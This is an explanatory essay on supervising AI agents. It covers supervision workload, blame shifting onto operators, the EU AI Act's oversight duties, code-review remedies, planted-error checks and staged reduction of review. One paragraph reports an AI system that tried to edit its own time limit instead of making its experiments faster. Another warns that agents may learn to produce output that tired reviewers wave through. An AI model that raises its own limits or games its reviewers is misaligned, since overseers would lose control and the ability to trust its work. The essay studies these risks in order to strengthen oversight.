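Other recent evidence suggests that human work isn't about to stop progress at these companies. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, named AI that helps build its successors as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, in an interview published on 29 November. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. But neither shows that people are spending less time on supervision, because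 a company can also keep up by having its staff supervise for more of the day.

Supervision time per task is probably falling, but the total can still rise. Suppose that better agents cut the employee's supervision from 45 minutes a task to 20, and that she goes from two 90-minute tasks a day to eight. Her supervision rises from 90 minutes a day to 160. The time she actually saves also rises, from 90 minutes a day to more than nine hours, so the agents are more worthwhile than before. But she still needs those 160 minutes, and a dashboard that shows 86 minutes saved on every task gives her manager no reason to set them aside.

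## Giving supervision time, authority and limits

An employer who sets aside no time for supervision can still blame the supervisor when an agent fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who also studied Sepsis Watch, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they barely control. In her account, blaming the operator protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by giving way in a crash.

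*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes how Detroit police arrested a Black man solely because a facial recognition system had wrongly matched him. All three companies that produced the system blamed the people who ran the investigation. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to use the system.

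Passi and Singh argue that people who use AI agents risk the same treatment. When OpenAI announced an "agent mode" for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control" because the agent would ask permission before doing anything of consequence. But someone who approves a command to delete branches without seeing which ones is in control only in the sense that the agent asked permission.

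### Rules that require a human

Green examined 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. He argues that none of these approaches gives reliable protection.

An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone rubber-stamp them. Discretion helps only if people know when to use it, and most of the research Green reviews suggests they don't. Police overseeing live facial recognition in London judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often depart from algorithms' advice, but frequently by detaining defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing. None of the seven documents defines "meaningful" input. They suggest giving overseers explanations of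 the algorithm's advice, but in some studies explanations made people trust wrong advice more.

Green's second criticism is that such rules make it easier to adopt bad systems. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score is pointless if it can't change any sentence, and that if it can, it needs to be good enough for that job, which telling judges to be careful doesn't ensure.

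He would have agencies justify each algorithm in writing, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and wait for public review and approval before using the algorithm. If officials wouldn't trust an algorithm without frequent human corrections, they should improve it or stop using it.

Green's own article contains some of the evidence for a reply. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. In some experiments, people also made better use of an algorithm's advice when they had to reach a preliminary decision before seeing it. Green says it is an open question how effective human oversight can be, though he doubts that training and design can fully fix its problems.

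Other researchers have more confidence in design. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) argues that oversight can work if organisations deliberately arrange the people, the technology and the institution to support it. The paper counts oversight as effective only if it makes harm less frequent and less severe, including harm the overseers cause. Green could accept that standard. The disagreement is about how often organisations will meet it, which a framework can't show without trials.

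Green's cases also differ from much of the work people give to agents. Many involve predictions about a person's future, which officials can't check at the time and often make less accurately than the algorithm. By contrast, a developer can test an agent's code, and the charity's finance officer knows that the trustees are disputing the roofing bill. So Green's doubts about whether people will catch errors apply most to work that is nearly as hard to check as to do. But he also argues that even reliable overseers would give agency leaders and suppliers a way to avoid answering for their own decisions.

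### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets detailed requirements for human oversight, but only for "high-risk" systems. These include systems used in education, hiring, credit scoring, public administration and medicine, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). An agent that screens job applicants could well be covered, but one that fixes bugs in an ordinary app probably would not be.

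Article 14 mostly concerns providers, the companies that develop these systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text, under which a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable overseers to:

- understand its capacities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
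- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*).

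Neither set of duties applies yet, because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in an annex to the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) confirms that the delay covers both providers and deployers. But both must already take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy".

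None of these oversight duties requires anyone to measure time or staffing. "Necessary support" could reasonably include enough hours to do the job, but neither Article 14 nor the rule on appointing overseers mentions hours, caseloads or a minimum time per case. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources for oversight, according to activemind.legal's *Article 26* page. The closest thing to a staffing rule is that when a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it. That rule has exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum, and it doesn't specify how long either person should spend.

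The word "effectively" in Article 14 may still force some organisations to measure their oversight. A company would struggle to show that a clerk with ten seconds per case oversees effectively. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that the article demands more than a person's presence, but notes that a threshold is hard to set when nobody can say what counts as "safe enough".

*How to Test for Compliance* describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive trials of whether oversight works. A checklist might ask whether the company has appointed and trained an overseer. A trial might put wrong decisions in front of that overseer and count how many get through. Technical standards will probably influence which approach companies take, because the Act presumes that a system meeting an official standard complies with the matching requirement. As of October 2026, the standards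 bodies had published only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Passi and Singh think the phrase "human in the loop" makes oversight sound like a matter of where to put a person. They propose four conditions the person needs.

- Knowledge is understanding what the agent can do, how it tends to fail and what its controls are for.
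- Observation is being able to see and interpret the agent's steps, assumptions and use of tools, as well as its output.
- Control is being able to direct the agent, for instance by limiting its data or forbidding certain actions.
- Intervention is stepping in to pause, redirect, undo or stop the agent's work before errors build up.

Intervention depends on the other conditions, since a pause button is little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. The builders of the agents Passi and Singh observed had concentrated on intervention and sometimes control. Passi and Singh suggest this is partly because adding a confirmation prompt is easier than designing a usable account of what the agent has done.

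Control over an agent can also be weaker than it looks if the agent is able to change its own limits. In 2024 Sakana AI tested a system called the AI Scientist, which ran experiments under a time limit. When some experiments took too long, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

Passi and Singh recommend that builders let users click on part of an output to see the steps behind it. They also want builders to explain what each setting does and to match the detail to the user. An expert doing risky work would get full traces, while a novice would get alerts and short summaries. The clickable output needs testing, because the similar display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried did not clearly help people catch more errors.

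Passi and Singh argue that deployers should secure access to an agent's logs and the right to an independent assessment before anything goes wrong. Deployers should also decide in advance what counts as an incident, and include cases like the one in the fly laboratory, where a wrong method produced the right number. They should name the people who can halt an agent, revoke its passwords or demand that it redo the work, and give them time, training and staff. Passi and Singh want this work recognised as part of the job instead of added informally to a full workload. They also want teams and whole organisations to have their own review procedures, so that oversight doesn't depend on one person.

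These recommendations come from fieldwork and interviews, not from a trial comparing organisations that followed them with organisations that didn't. They also create work, because somebody has to read the logs, run the training and investigate the incidents. An employer who adopts the recommendations without paying for those hours will add to the uncounted work.

### Which remedies reviewers prefer

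Newman and colleagues asked developers which strategies they had seen people use to cope with code review, and which two they considered most helpful. About 640 people answered each question. The table shows a selection of the answers.

| Strategy | Had used it or seen it used | Put it in their top two |
|---|---|---|
| Expect authors to review their own change first | 41% | 27% |
| Tell reviewers more about what the author intended | 36% | 26% |
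| Write down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Have management encourage or reward review | 27% | 16% |
| Require a change to be ready before review | 41% | 15% |
| Block changes that are too large or complex | 18% | 11% |
| Assign more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |
| Offer training or sessions for sharing knowledge | 12% | 10% |
| Discuss review norms in meetings or messages | 22% | 3% |

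Newman and colleagues warn that a strategy people report as helpful has not been shown to work. A rarely used strategy may also rank low because few people have tried it. The survey went to people who review code, which favored remedies that give work back to code authors. A company could test self-review by assigning it to randomly chosen teams, planting the same defects in every team's changes, and comparing the defects caught and the total hours spent by authors and reviewers.

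### Time and volume

The most direct way to give reviewers enough time is to count review as work. If a team needs 20 hours a week for review, its manager has to remove 20 hours of other work, or reviewers won't really have that time. Reviewers described pressure to produce rather than time set aside for review. One mentioned a performance target of merging three pull requests a week, and another said an official push for review would speed things up, since "everyone wants things to go super fast here".

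The evidence that extra time helps is mostly opinion. When developers ranked ways to manage their own attention, they rated allocating more time to review about as highly as being selective about what they review within each change. Newman and colleagues recommend mentioning review work in performance evaluations, but warn that employees can easily game a single number. If an employer rewards the number of reviews, employees may just approve more changes without comment.

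Time may also not be enough if the job is badly designed. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of tutors overseeing AI, treats bad work design as a way oversight can fail, as well as a burden on staff. Overseers need to be able to stay attentive and have a reason to do so, but a very accurate system can leave them feeling useless. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) calls work design an overlooked part of the problem.

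A team can also address a shortage of review time by limiting how much work its agents produce. If it has ten hours a week for review and a careful review takes 30 minutes, it can review 20 changes properly. If its agents produce 60, reviewers can spend ten minutes on each, or 40 changes can wait. With a cap of 20, the team finishes less work, but the manager has to decide whether to find more reviewers, accept less output or let some changes through unreviewed, rather than leaving reviewers to make that decision by reading faster.

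Limits on the size of each change are easier to enforce than a cap on the total, but they save less work. An author who has to split a large change into five parts spends time splitting it and describing each part, and the reviewer gets five requests instead of one. Each part is easier to read, but somebody still has to check that the parts work together.

Self-review by authors, the most popular remedy in the table, moves work to the person who knows what the agent was supposed to do. This can save time overall, as in the earlier example of the report with five readers, but authors may skip it. One engineering manager Newman and colleagues interviewed asks his team to run a review agent on their changes before submitting them. To check whether they did, he asks the AI the same question himself, so he now supervises the self-review as well.

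Authors also have a reason to approve their own work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that whoever oversees an agent should not benefit when its output is approved. On that principle, self-review can reduce a second reviewer's workload but can't replace that reviewer where much is at stake.

### Skill and attention

Overseers need to be able to do the work themselves, but people who hand a task to a machine tend to lose the skill. Mitchell and colleagues therefore suggest that overseers regularly do the task without AI. If a task takes 90 minutes by hand and 45 with an agent, including supervision, each practice session adds 45 minutes. An employee who does one task in ten by hand gives up a tenth of the time the agent would have saved.

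They also propose breaks, shifts and moving people between tasks. Attention among Anthropic's testers fell after 50 approval prompts, which gives some support for breaks, though nobody tested whether a break would have restored it. Rotation has a clearer disadvantage, because a new reviewer has to learn the project and the old one has to hand it over. Many developers in the survey had instead narrowed the range of code they reviewed, and rated this among the more helpful ways to manage their attention. A sensible compromise might be to rotate people between supervising and doing the work within the same area, so that they keep their knowledge of it.

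Deliberate friction means making approval harder, for instance by asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the agent's, or to name the assumption their approval rests on. The experiments Green cites give the first method some support, but they tested single pieces of advice, not long agent runs. The first method also requires reviewers to do part of the agent's task themselves. That may be worthwhile for a decision about a patient, but it would defeat the purpose of using an agent to rename files. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance. Users who dislike the friction enough may find a way to turn it off.

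Another form of friction is to plant known errors and see whether reviewers catch them. Unlike a count of approvals, this measures attention directly. But somebody has to write realistic errors and make sure they never reach a customer. The results are also imprecise when few errors are planted. A reviewer who catches 14 of 20 might have a true detection rate anywhere from about 46% to 88%. Mitchell and colleagues call this kind of monitoring workplace surveillance and warn that employers could reuse the results to judge performance. They would respond to a missed error with a break, a change of task or retraining.

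### Automated reviewers

Automated reviewers don't get tired, and Anthropic's classifier caught far more dangerous commands than its human testers did. In code review, though, developers who used AI had no less difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. This may be partly because the tools need supervision too. In a survey by Newman and colleagues, 55% of respondents had written project-specific instructions for AI review or seen this done, and 26% found configuring it an effort at least half the time.

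Somebody also has to judge the AI review comments. One interviewee described comments that seemed sensible but were wrong, and people who acted on them introduced problems into the code. Another didn't run AI review on colleagues' changes because they would then be responsible for verifying everything it produced. A developer was embarrassed after their agent posted many dubious comments at once on a colleague's change.

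Respondents rated running several AI reviewers on one change among the better ways to make AI review more accurate, and 55% had used it or seen it used. But one interviewee noticed that the reviewers sometimes caught the same issues, in which case the extra ones give people more to read without much more protection. Automated review probably saves the most labour when it checks something definite, such as whether a file has changed, and nobody has to read the result unless the check fails.

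### Reducing review in stages

An organisation can also plan to reduce supervision as evidence builds up. Suppose a clinic lets an AI system prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

Under the plan, the physician knows when the most demanding work will end, whereas people who are expected to read every request indefinitely gradually stop doing so. The narrow list of treatments also limits the harm from an error. But any decision to relax supervision should depend on how many errors the reviewer found and how many they would have missed, not just the number of patients.

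If a reviewer checks *n* cases and finds no errors, the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is roughly

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{q \times n}$$

where q is the share of errors the reviewer would catch. A perfect reviewer who finds nothing wrong in 100 cases can rule out error rates above about 3%. After 500 cases the limit is 0.6%. A reviewer who catches only half of all errors can rule out rates above about 6% and 1.2%. A harm that affects one patient in 1,000 would probably not appear among the first 500 at all.

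The weekly sample has a similar weakness. If the physician checks 20 prescriptions a week and 1% of all prescriptions are wrong, the sample will include a wrong one in only about 18% of weeks. If an update to the system raised the error rate to 5%, the sample would include a wrong one in about 64% of weeks.

A sound schedule would therefore move to the next stage only when the results meet a threshold set in advance. Planted errors would help estimate how many the physician misses. Some bad decisions show up only later, as a rash or a condition that doesn't improve, so someone should follow up with patients. The weekly sample should be random, perhaps with extra cases from patients with unusual histories. Full approval should return if the supplier changes the model or the clinic extends the list of treatments. The physician also needs the power to stop the system. All of this takes paid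 hours, some of them long after the system has begun to save time.

### Ending human review

Some people would go further and remove human review from software development. Newman and colleagues cite Martin Monperrus, who argues in his 2026 paper *The End of Code Review* that coding agents supersede human inspection, and the company StrongDM, which instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans." OpenAI and StrongDM have both built what they call software factories, or something close to them, in which agents develop software with little or no human involvement.

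On this view, companies miss out on the productivity that AI promises because people spend time deliberating over each change. An agent that can write a change in minutes saves little time if the change then waits days for approval. Evidence from the company told to double its output gives this argument some support, because reverts did not become more common as human review declined. And if many approvals are already silent, ending them may remove less protection than it seems.

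Others require human review of all pull requests. According to Newman and colleagues, these include OWASP, which publishes guidance on software security, and Debian, a volunteer project that produces an operating system. Both organizations cite security and the need for human responsibility. Some developers also rely on review to keep up with their own product. One interviewee called review "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening", so he hesitated to let his review agent run unattended.

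Mitchell and colleagues object to the broader claim that better-aligned AI will make oversight obsolete, because it assumes advances nobody has yet demonstrated. That objection could become outdated quickly, since agents keep improving. Their more durable argument is that a flexible system serves people who want different things, so it will sometimes do the wrong thing for somebody. They also warn of a feedback loop. If developers train agents on approvals from tired people, the agents may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed output that tired people approve.

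The two sides could agree about many kinds of work. Human review adds little if an error is easy to undo and a test or a user will soon reveal it. Review is much harder to give up when the damage is permanent, or when only someone who knows the situation could tell that anything is wrong. Even without review, people still have to supervise agents by writing tests, setting limits and repairing what fails.

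If a company ends review, it at least stops pretending that somebody has read the code. It also can no longer blame a reviewer, although it could still blame whoever wrote the agent's instructions.
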